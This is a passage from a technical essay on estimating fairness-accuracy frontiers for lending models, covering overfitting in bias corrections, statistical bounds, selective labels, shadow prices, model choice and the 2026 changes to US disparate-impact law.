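This also affects the comparison between methods. Feature rescaling had the most opportunities to benefit from luck, with about 2,300 candidates, compared with 420 for each gradient-based correction and 15 for optimal transport projection. Transport projection had a different advantage, since the test set also determined when to stop training its new model. Small differences between the curves are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

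A lender needs three separate samples to avoid an overly optimistic curve. It can fit models on the first, select the frontier on the second and report bias and loss on the third. Some of the selected models may be dominated on the third sample, which is useful to know before choosing one.

### Overfitting on the Bank Marketing data

When one group is small, setting aside a third sample leaves even fewer of its records for the other two. In the Bank Marketing data, Franks and Miroshnikov compared people aged 25 to 59 with a protected group made up of everyone else, which had only 2,261 of the 41,188 records. An even split left about 1,130 of those in the training half.

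Tree rebalancing did worst on these data, and optimal transport projection did best. Franks and Miroshnikov blame overfitting to the outcomes, since tree rebalancing had 40 coefficients, the most free parameters of any method that used the outcomes directly. Transport projection was also flexible, but it was trained on adjusted scores instead of outcomes.

Forty coefficients are few compared with 20,594 training records, so the number of parameters may not be the whole explanation. The trees had already learned from these records, and reweighting the trees lets the algorithm keep fitting the same records after early stopping has ended the original training. Algorithm 1 can fit the corrections on a separate holdout set, which would avoid this, but the experiments used the training set.

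Franks and Miroshnikov's solution was to remove the outcomes from the loss. If the original model gives someone a score of $q$ and the corrected model gives $p$, the new loss is

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The new loss is zero when the corrected score equals the original score, and it grows as they move apart. For example, suppose the original score is 0.7 and the person does not open a deposit. The usual cross-entropy falls as the corrected score approaches 0, while the new loss is lowest at 0.7 whether or not the person opens a deposit. If the corrected score is 0.6, the new loss is 0.023.

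With this loss, tree rebalancing and Shapley rebalancing overtook feature rescaling and came close to transport projection. Additive correction, which had overfitted less, hardly changed. The improvement supports the overfitting explanation, but the evidence comes from one data set and from the same test half in which the problem was found. A drawback of the new loss is that it penalises any change to the original scores, including one that would correct a mistake.

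### The price of estimation and the price of fairness

Limited data and a fairness requirement both raise the loss. Chzhen and Schreuder separate the two effects for regression with squared error. Suppose a method must, with high probability, reduce unfairness to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of $U^*$, the unfairness of the best unconstrained predictor. Apart from constant factors, its worst-case excess loss is at least

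$$\max\big\{r_n,\;(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,U^*\big\}.$$

Here $r_n$ is the smallest worst-case excess loss achievable with $n$ observations and no fairness requirement. The other term is the paper's closed-form frontier, the loss that the fairness requirement adds even with unlimited data.

A method can provably achieve this bound, up to constants, in a linear model with $p$ normally distributed features, normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a fixed offset for each of $K$ groups. In this model, the error added by estimation is $\sigma^2(p+K)/n$, leaving out a term for the required confidence.

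With 20 features, two groups, noise variance 1, $U^*=0.04$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the fairness requirement adds $0.5^2\times0.04=0.01$ to the loss, and estimation error adds $22/n$. With 500 people, estimation error adds 0.044, which is most of the loss, so the fairness requirement barely changes the loss's order of magnitude. The two terms are equal at 2,200 people. With 22,000, estimation error adds only 0.001, and collecting more data can't reduce the loss much below 0.01. The unknown constants make these crossover points rough, but the calculation suggests when a lender should collect more data and when it should reconsider the budget.

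### Confidence intervals for a trade-off curve

The lower bound describes the worst case for a class of problems, but a lender also wants to know how uncertain the curve is for its own data. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) measured one model's trade-off curve on two test samples from the COMPAS data. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve looked clearly worse. Someone who thought the curves came from different methods might have wrongly rejected one of the methods.

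They estimate the smallest fairness violation attainable in a chosen model class at a given accuracy. To trace how this minimum changes with accuracy, they train a single neural network that takes the penalty weight as an extra input. They sample many weights during training, so the developer can later enter any weight and get the corresponding classifier. They report that this takes at most a tenth of the computation needed to train separate models.

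The next step is to measure accuracy and bias on a held-out calibration set of $n$ people. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval that extends $\sqrt{\log(40)/(2n)}$ on either side of the measured value, which is 0.043 for 1,000 people and 0.014 for 10,000. Combining the intervals for accuracy and bias gives a range for the lowest attainable fairness violation.

The upper end of the range is easier to justify. If a model has accuracy of at least 0.80 and a violation of at most 0.06, the best violation at that accuracy is no more than 0.06. The lower end also depends on how close the trained network comes to the best model in its class, which can't be measured from a calibration set alone. If a rival method's curve lies above the whole range, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and the method is probably inefficient. The guarantee covers only one point on the curve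 at a time, so a lender who picks a point after inspecting the whole curve needs a stronger guarantee that covers every point at once.

### How estimation error shifts losses between groups

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, by Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, provides a guarantee that holds for every point on the frontier at once, though its frontier is the trade-off between two groups' errors. The lender must use one linear model for both groups, even though their outcomes follow different linear relationships. It minimises $\lambda$ times group 0's squared error plus $1-\lambda$ times group 1's.

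Suppose there is one feature with the same spread in both groups, its best coefficient is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, and $\lambda=0.5$. The best shared coefficient is 2, which gives each group 1 unit more error than its own best coefficient would. If the lender estimates 2.1 instead, this excess error rises to 1.21 for group 0 and falls to 0.81 for group 1. The weighted average rises by only 0.01, but each group's error changes by about 20 times as much. An almost optimal estimate can therefore split error between the groups noticeably differently from how the lender intended.

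The estimation error also depends on what the lender already knows about the features. If the feature's variance is four times as large in group 1, the best shared coefficient is $(1+4\times3)/5=2.6$. A lender who knew both groups' coefficients but thought the variance ratio was 3 would choose 2.5. Fallah and colleagues show that misjudging the ratio in this way adds an error proportional to the squared distance between the groups' coefficients. This error disappears if the lender knows the features' variances and covariances, perhaps from a large file of applications without outcomes.

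The best way to divide the sample between groups depends on whether the covariances are known. If they are, the lender should sample more people from the group that has more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. If they aren't, and the groups are very different, it should sample the groups more evenly. Even with equal samples, estimation can harm one group more than the other. In a simulation with 30 people per group and 15 features, the average increase in error was larger for the group with more widely spread features.

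The guarantee for the whole frontier bounds the distance between the errors of the estimated models and those of their targets for all values of $\lambda$ at once, so a lender may inspect the fitted models before choosing $\lambda$. With enough data, the distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_0}+1/\sqrt{n_1}$, so scarce data on either group limits the accuracy of the whole curve. The proof assumes that neither the features nor the noise have heavy tails, and that the features' projection onto any direction doesn't concentrate too closely around zero. The bound also contains a constant that depends on unknown properties of the population, so it shows how fast the distance shrinks but doesn't give the lender an interval to plot.

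### Outcomes the lender never sees

All these methods assume that the sample includes outcomes for everyone, but a lender observes repayment only for the people it approves. Suppose 1,000 people applied last year and the lender approved 600, of whom 540 repaid. A new model would approve 500 of those 600, including 470 who repaid, and refuse everybody else. It makes 100 errors among the 600, an error rate of 17%. But nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid, so the model's error rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The acceptance-rate gap doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the model's decisions.

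Liu, Molinari and Velez, in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, offer two approaches, one of which makes no assumption about how the lender chose whom to approve. When the measures are the error rate and statistical parity, they characterise every frontier consistent with the data. They also provide a criterion for whether any pattern of missing outcomes could put the current rule on the frontier. If none could, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done. This could help someone challenging a lender's model, since the lender couldn't defend it by pointing to the missing data.

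The other approach estimates a single frontier, with confidence sets and a test for less discriminatory alternatives. It assumes that approval is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The estimator can then give more weight to outcomes that were less likely to be observed. For example, if the lender approved a quarter of applicants with a certain profile, each observed outcome for that profile is counted four times.

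Many lenders would fail the second assumption. A lender with a strict cut-off approves nobody below it, so it has no outcomes to reweight for those applicants. The first assumption fails if loan officers relied on information missing from the data. In either case, the wider set of possible frontiers is more credible, even if it gives the lender less guidance.

### Estimating the best possible curve from soft labels

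*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues) estimates the best possible curve without training any candidate models. The data are each person's group and a soft label, the probability $c$ of the favourable outcome given the person's features and group. Without a fairness requirement, the best decision for a person is wrong with probability $\min(c,1-c)$, and averaging this over the sample estimates the lowest possible error rate.

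Under statistical parity, the penalty shifts each group's approval threshold by $\omega/(2\pi_a)$, where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of the population, so the method has to estimate those shares first. Sharma and colleagues use one sample to estimate the shares and thresholds, and a separate one to estimate error and bias. They then repeatedly halve a range of possible penalty weights until the bias reaches the desired level. They use a similar procedure for equal opportunity.

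The estimates approach the true values as the sample grows if the soft labels are exact and continuously distributed within each group. The six cells of applicants used earlier would violate the second condition. Small groups again need more data. At a weight of 0.05, with 10,000 people in the first sample, the bound on the average error in a group's threshold is 0.001 if the group makes up half the population, but 0.015 if it makes up a tenth.

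On the Adult census data, Sharma and colleagues used a logistic regression's scores as imperfect soft labels, and the estimated curve still lay below those of the competing methods. A lower bound should lie below them, but this doesn't prove that the curve is accurate. If the true probability is 0.7 and the soft label is 0.9, the estimate counts an unavoidable error of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Overconfident labels can make an efficient model look improvable. The decision rule behind the curve also uses group membership, so a US lender may be unable to achieve even an exactly estimated curve.

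## The multiplier as a price and the choice of a model

A lender that has estimated its frontier still has to choose one model from it. The Lagrange multiplier $\omega$ gives the price of reducing bias at each point on the frontier. It is minus the slope of the frontier function, so for small changes it is the reduction in loss per extra unit of bias permitted. Economists call this a shadow price because nobody pays it in a market.

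### Turning loss into errors and money

In the six-cell example, the loss is the error rate, the bias is the gap between the groups' approval rates, and the multiplier between a gap of 1/3 and parity is 0.10. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point therefore adds $0.10\times0.01=0.001$ to the error rate. If 100,000 people apply each year, the lender makes 100 more wrong decisions. At $1,000 each, these cost $100,000 a year for each point. A lender that can't randomise has to go from 1/3 to zero in one step, so for that lender $100,000 is only the average cost per point.

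The conversion to money works only if both kinds of error cost the same. To reach parity, the lender refuses the cell of group A whose members have a 60% chance of repaying. For every 100 people in that cell, it turns away 60 good payers and avoids 40 defaults, which adds 20 errors, or $20,000 at $1,000 each. But suppose a lost good payer costs $1,000 in interest and a default costs $4,000. Refusing the 100 people then saves $160,000 and costs $60,000, so the lender gains $100,000. With those costs, it should never have approved anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. A lender that wants a price in money should measure the loss in money before tracing the frontier.

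### Why weights from different studies don't compare

Multiplying the loss by $k$ and the bias by $c$ multiplies $\omega$ by $k/c$. A developer who records bias in percentage points instead of fractions gets a weight 100 times smaller, and one who computes cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones gets a weight 1.44 times larger. A reader can undo these differences by rescaling. But no constant converts squared error into cross-entropy. Nor does any constant convert an absolute gap into a squared one, as the earlier regression example showed.

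One way to remove the units is to use percentages. The ratio $\omega b/V(b)$ is the percentage rise in loss when the lender tightens its budget by 1%. For the shrinking family at a budget of 0.05, it is $0.2\times0.05/0.225\approx0.044$. This only partly solves the problem, because squaring the bias measure halves the ratio, and the multiplier still depends on the model family.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the price

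*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) considers whether a planner facing uncertain costs should order a quantity of production or announce a price and let producers respond. The same comparison applies to a lender that writes its policy before training on new data, with a bias budget as the quantity and a penalty weight as the price.

In the shrinking family, cutting the original bias of 0.10 by an amount $r$ brings the multiplier to $4r$. Suppose the lender expects this on average, but knows that on the new data the multiplier will be 0.1 higher or lower, with equal probability. If it fixes the budget at 0.05, the bias is certain and the multiplier is 0.3 or 0.1. If it fixes the weight at 0.2, training stops at a bias of 0.075 if the multiplier is higher than $4r$ and 0.025 if it is lower.

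Which is better depends on how quickly the harm grows. Let $c$ be the rate at which the price rises as the lender cuts bias, which is 4 here. Let $h$ be the rate at which the harm from one more unit of bias rises as bias grows, in the same units as the loss. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the price, Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of fixing the price is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c-h).$$

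With $\sigma=0.1$, this is 0.00125 if every unit of bias does equal harm ($h=0$), and $-0.0025$ if $h=12$. A fixed price is therefore better when harm is roughly proportional to bias, perhaps because each person wrongly refused suffers about as much regardless of how many others are refused. A budget is better when harm rises steeply beyond some point, as it does with legal thresholds. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as a sign of disparate impact, so a small increase in bias can expose an employer to a lawsuit.

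A lender with one model can avoid choosing between a price and a budget by looking at the whole curve before deploying anything. The choice matters more for a bank with many models. Suppose reducing bias by $r$ raises the multiplier to $4r$ for credit cards and $12r$ for mortgages, and the bank wants to reduce the two biases by 0.08 in total. Cutting each by 0.04 adds 0.0128 to the combined loss. A common price of 0.24 cuts credit card bias by 0.06 and mortgage bias by 0.02, and adds only 0.0096. But it leaves most of the mortgage bias in place, and fairer credit card decisions don't help people who can't get a mortgage. Separate budgets seem easier to defend here, even though they add more to the combined loss.

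### Who sets the price

A lender's choice of model reveals how much it values a unit of bias reduction, which the shape of the frontier doesn't determine. A lender that picks model 2 from the four fitted models in the first section acts as if one unit of bias were worth between 0.2 and about 0.83 units of loss. If its choice for another product, with the same measures, implies a value of 0.05, the lender should be able to explain the difference.

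In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan start from the values of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about total benefits and how groups share them. They conclude that the planner's concern for equity should change the decision thresholds but not the prediction.

A lending example shows the reasoning. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1, a default costs 1, and the planner attaches an extra value $e$ to approving someone from a particular group. Approving a person with repayment probability $p$ is worth $p-(1-p)+e$, which is positive if

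$$p>\frac12-\frac e2 .$$

The extra value affects only the threshold. A planner with strong views on equity still wants the most accurate $p$, because a worse estimate leads to worse decisions at any threshold. With $e=0.16$ for group B and $-0.16$ for group A, the threshold is 0.42 for B and 0.58 for A, the same as with a penalty weight of 0.08 in the six-cell example.

The argument is a good reason not to distort a score when the decision-maker can use group membership. US lenders can't use it, so they can't set separate thresholds. If the only tools left are the score and a common threshold, the planner may have to change the score. Franks and Miroshnikov designed their corrections for this situation.

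### What a frontier can show about less discriminatory alternatives

Courts applying US discrimination law ask a narrower question than the planner does. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent. Cen and colleagues describe the three steps courts follow in employment cases. The plaintiff shows that the practice affects groups differently. The employer then shows that it serves a legitimate business need. To win, the plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship.

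On a graph with bias on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, the first step establishes the contested model's bias and the second its loss. An alternative is any attainable point to the left of the model and no higher, meaning it has less bias and no more loss. If the model lies above its family's frontier, such a point exists, and nobody has to agree on a price for bias because reducing it doesn't increase loss.

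In practice, much depends on how strictly a court reads "as well". In the shrinking family, the unconstrained model has a bias of 0.10 and a loss of 0.22. If the court insists on a loss of exactly 0.22, that family contains no alternative. If it tolerates a loss of 0.221, the bias can fall to 0.078, a cut of more than a fifth. The frontier is flat at this end, like any smooth frontier that levels off gradually, so the first reductions in bias add almost nothing to the loss. Sampling error makes the strict reading even harder to apply, because a lender would need a very large test set to detect a difference of 0.001.

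The doctrine also sets no limit on a model's total bias. A lender whose model lies exactly on the frontier passes the third step however large the model's bias is, provided that the court accepts the performance target, because the test rules out only bias that the lender could remove while still meeting that target.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The main federal statute for lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which Regulation B implements. From 1977 the regulation included an "effects test" borrowed from employment cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, deletes the test and adds a statement that the Act does not recognise it.

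The CFPB argues mainly from the text of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits but has no wording about effects comparable to "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB also worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when they design their policies. Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test, and that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that ECOA allows such claims. They also argue that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

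The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against it did not ask the court to suspend it while the case is pending, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company that sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

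Other federal agencies have moved the same way. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

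State law is another reason to keep looking for alternatives. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

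That objection could also apply to penalised training, because the developer uses group data to fit the model even if the finished model doesn't take it as an input. The objection is weaker against a search that trains models without group data and compares their bias afterwards, though the developer still chooses a model partly by its effect on groups.

### Auditing a large model with small ones

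A plaintiff who has to prove that an alternative exists rarely has the defendant's data or computing power. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the frontier on small models and extrapolating it. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's parameter count $N$ and number of training records $D$.

Their measure of performance is cross-entropy, and their measure of bias is the difference between the groups' average scores. They derive an upper bound on the frontier that has the form

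$$V(b)\;\approx\;A(N,D)+g(b).$$

The first term falls as the model and the data grow, in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}+D^{-\beta}$ plus a constant. The second term determines the curve's shape and depends only on the population. The plaintiff trains several small models at different penalty weights and, if possible, repeats this for a few sizes. The plaintiff then fits seven constants to the results, for which seven small models are enough in principle, and inserts the contested model's $N$ and $D$.

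Under the formula, changing the size of the model moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, so the multiplier at a given bias should be the same for small and large models. With the constants that Cen and colleagues fitted in one experiment, going from 10,000 to 1 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.084 at every level of bias.

The evidence for its accuracy is limited. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic records with 20 features and trained neural networks of several sizes, using 100 penalty weights with three runs each. They let group membership depend on the features, which violates an assumption of their theorem. One set of constants produced curves close to the measured frontiers at each size, and the frontiers' heights followed the predicted scaling almost perfectly. But they judged the fit of the curves from plots, without an error figure, and found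 that quite different constants fitted about as well. They also did not vary the amount of data. Fitting one formula to several sizes is easier than predicting a large model's frontier from small models, which a plaintiff would need to do.

A small error in the extrapolated frontier could decide a case. Suppose a contested model has a bias of 0.05 and a loss of 0.229, and the extrapolated frontier is the shrinking family's curve. That curve reaches a loss of 0.229 at a bias of 0.033, so the plaintiff would claim that the defendant could have cut a third of the bias without increasing the loss. If the curve is 0.004 too low, which is less than 2% of the loss, the model is already on the frontier and no less biased model has the same loss.

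Cen and colleagues call the method conservative, because trained models can only lie on or above the true frontier and the formula is an upper bound. This is right for the small models, apart from sampling error, but a mistake in $\alpha$ could put the extrapolated curve too low. They also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a fit that lies entirely below the measured points, which would make the contested model look further from the frontier. For now the method seems better suited to persuading a judge to grant access to the model, which they mention as a fallback, than to winning the case.

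### When the labels are biased

The price can have the wrong sign if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and 50 in each would repay, but the records wrongly list 20 of the good payers in group 1 as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records approves 50 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1, so its measured error rate is zero and the gap in approval rates is 0.20. If the lender also approves the other 20, the gap closes and the measured error rate rises to 10%. The measured price of parity is therefore 0.5 per unit of gap, even though the true error rate falls from 10% to zero.

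Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) studied this problem in *Unlocking Fairness*, using simulations in which they controlled label bias and selection bias. They knew the unbiased labels, so they could measure accuracy against them. Measured this way, fairness and accuracy could improve together, although the usual evaluation on biased labels showed a trade-off.

If the records are right and repayment rates differ between groups, the measured trade-off is real, and moving to parity produces real errors. The frontier looks the same whether the records are right or wrong, so the lender needs outside evidence about how the labels arose. Repayment is a better label than most because it depends less on somebody's judgement than an arrest or a performance review does. It can still reflect unequal treatment, for example if a lender charged one group higher interest and so made that group's loans harder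 to repay.

### How large the trade-off is in practice

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found little or no trade-off in several public-policy problems, including mental health outreach, housing inspections and support for students. They considered agencies that can help only a limited number of people and must choose those at highest risk. When they adjusted the selection thresholds by group so that people in need had similar chances of selection in every group, precision hardly changed.

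Their setting differs from lending in two ways that make a small trade-off more likely. The fairness measure resembles equal opportunity, which doesn't require equal selection rates when needs differ, and the agencies could use group membership.

Newer results are mixed. Chai and colleagues' 2026 bounds barely moved under equalised odds but fell noticeably under statistical parity. The 2025 FairLAB tests, which used the same measures on three data sets, allow a rough comparison of prices. For subgroups defined by three attributes, dividing the fall in F1 score by the reduction in the largest gap gives the average price of getting the gap down to 0.20 or less:

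| Data set | Fall in F1 | Reduction in gap | F1 lost per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Compas | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| FolkTables | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On FolkTables, each ten-point reduction in the gap lowered F1 by about three points, more than twice the loss on MEPS. FairLAB's models may not lie on the efficient frontier, so the true losses may be smaller. Even so, these results don't fit a general claim that fairness can be improved without losing performance, and a lender has little reason to assume that it will or won't lose performance before measuring its own frontier.

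### Models that are less accurate for both groups

A model on the bias-performance frontier can have a higher error rate than necessary in every group. In the six-cell example, the unconstrained rule has error rates of 0.267 in group A and 0.317 in group B, while the parity rule, which is also on the frontier, has error rates of 0.333 and 0.350.

Whether this makes the rule bad depends on what the groups want. Patients want accurate diagnoses, so a change that makes diagnoses worse for everybody is hard to justify. Balashankar and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients in which symptoms predicted heart attacks in white men, but no symptom did in white women. Requiring equal accuracy would mean diagnosing the men no better than chance. But loan applicants mostly want loans, and the parity rule's extra errors in group B are approvals of people with a 45% chance of repaying.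 Many of these people would welcome the loan, though a default could hurt them later.

When the concern is accuracy, Balashankar and colleagues compare each group's accuracy with the best any model achieves for that group, instead of with the other group's accuracy. In their synthetic example from the first section, strict equality leaves the two groups 28% and 22% short of those best accuracies, while the point they prefer leaves them 14% and 18% short. In training, they penalise both the total shortfall and its variance across groups. They prove that the result is at least as accurate for every group as strict equality, but only under convexity assumptions and when fairness and accuracy conflict strongly. They estimate the best accuracies by training a model on each group alone, and revise an estimate if a joint model does better.

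In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) show the same kind of inefficiency on US employment data. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty on individual unfairness and plotted the losses for men and women. In all three samples, varying the penalty's weight moved the models well away from the frontier between the two groups' losses, so other models were better for one group without being worse for the other.

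Their method, BADR, searches only among models that are efficient for the groups. An inner problem minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, $\lambda F_0+(1-\lambda)F_1$, and an outer problem chooses $\lambda$ to minimise whichever fairness measure the developer has picked. For example, suppose one shared coefficient $\theta$ must serve both groups, with excess losses

$$F_0=(\theta-1)^2,\qquad F_1=4(\theta-3)^2 .$$

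Equal weights give $\theta=2.6$ and losses of 2.56 and 0.64. If the developer wants equal losses, the outer problem raises $\lambda$ to 2/3, which gives $\theta\approx2.33$ and a loss of 1.78 for each group. In tests on real data with seven unfairness measures, Tanji and colleagues report that BADR improved the chosen measure compared with other group-efficient methods, without lowering accuracy.

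BADR can do less when a model can serve each group separately. In the six cells, the decisions for group A don't affect group B's errors, so every pair of positive weights leads to the same unconstrained rule, and the approval gap stays at 2/3. A developer who wants statistical parity from a very flexible model would probably run into the same limit and have to accept more errors in at least one group.

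Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura use the frontier between two groups' errors to show when the conflict arises, distinguishing balanced from skewed data. In balanced data, each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule. A planner can then equalise errors by moving between the two groups' best rules, which always helps one group and hurts the other. In skewed data, one group has the lower error even under the other's best rule, and full equality requires more error for both.

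Adding 5 units of unavoidable error to $F_1$ makes the example skewed. At $\theta=3$, the best value for group 1, its loss is 5 and the other group's is 4. The losses don't become equal until $\theta\approx3.33$, where both are 5.44. BADR would stop at 3, because every larger value is worse for both groups. Liang and colleagues keep the points between 3 and 3.33 on their frontier, since a planner who cares enough about equality could prefer them.
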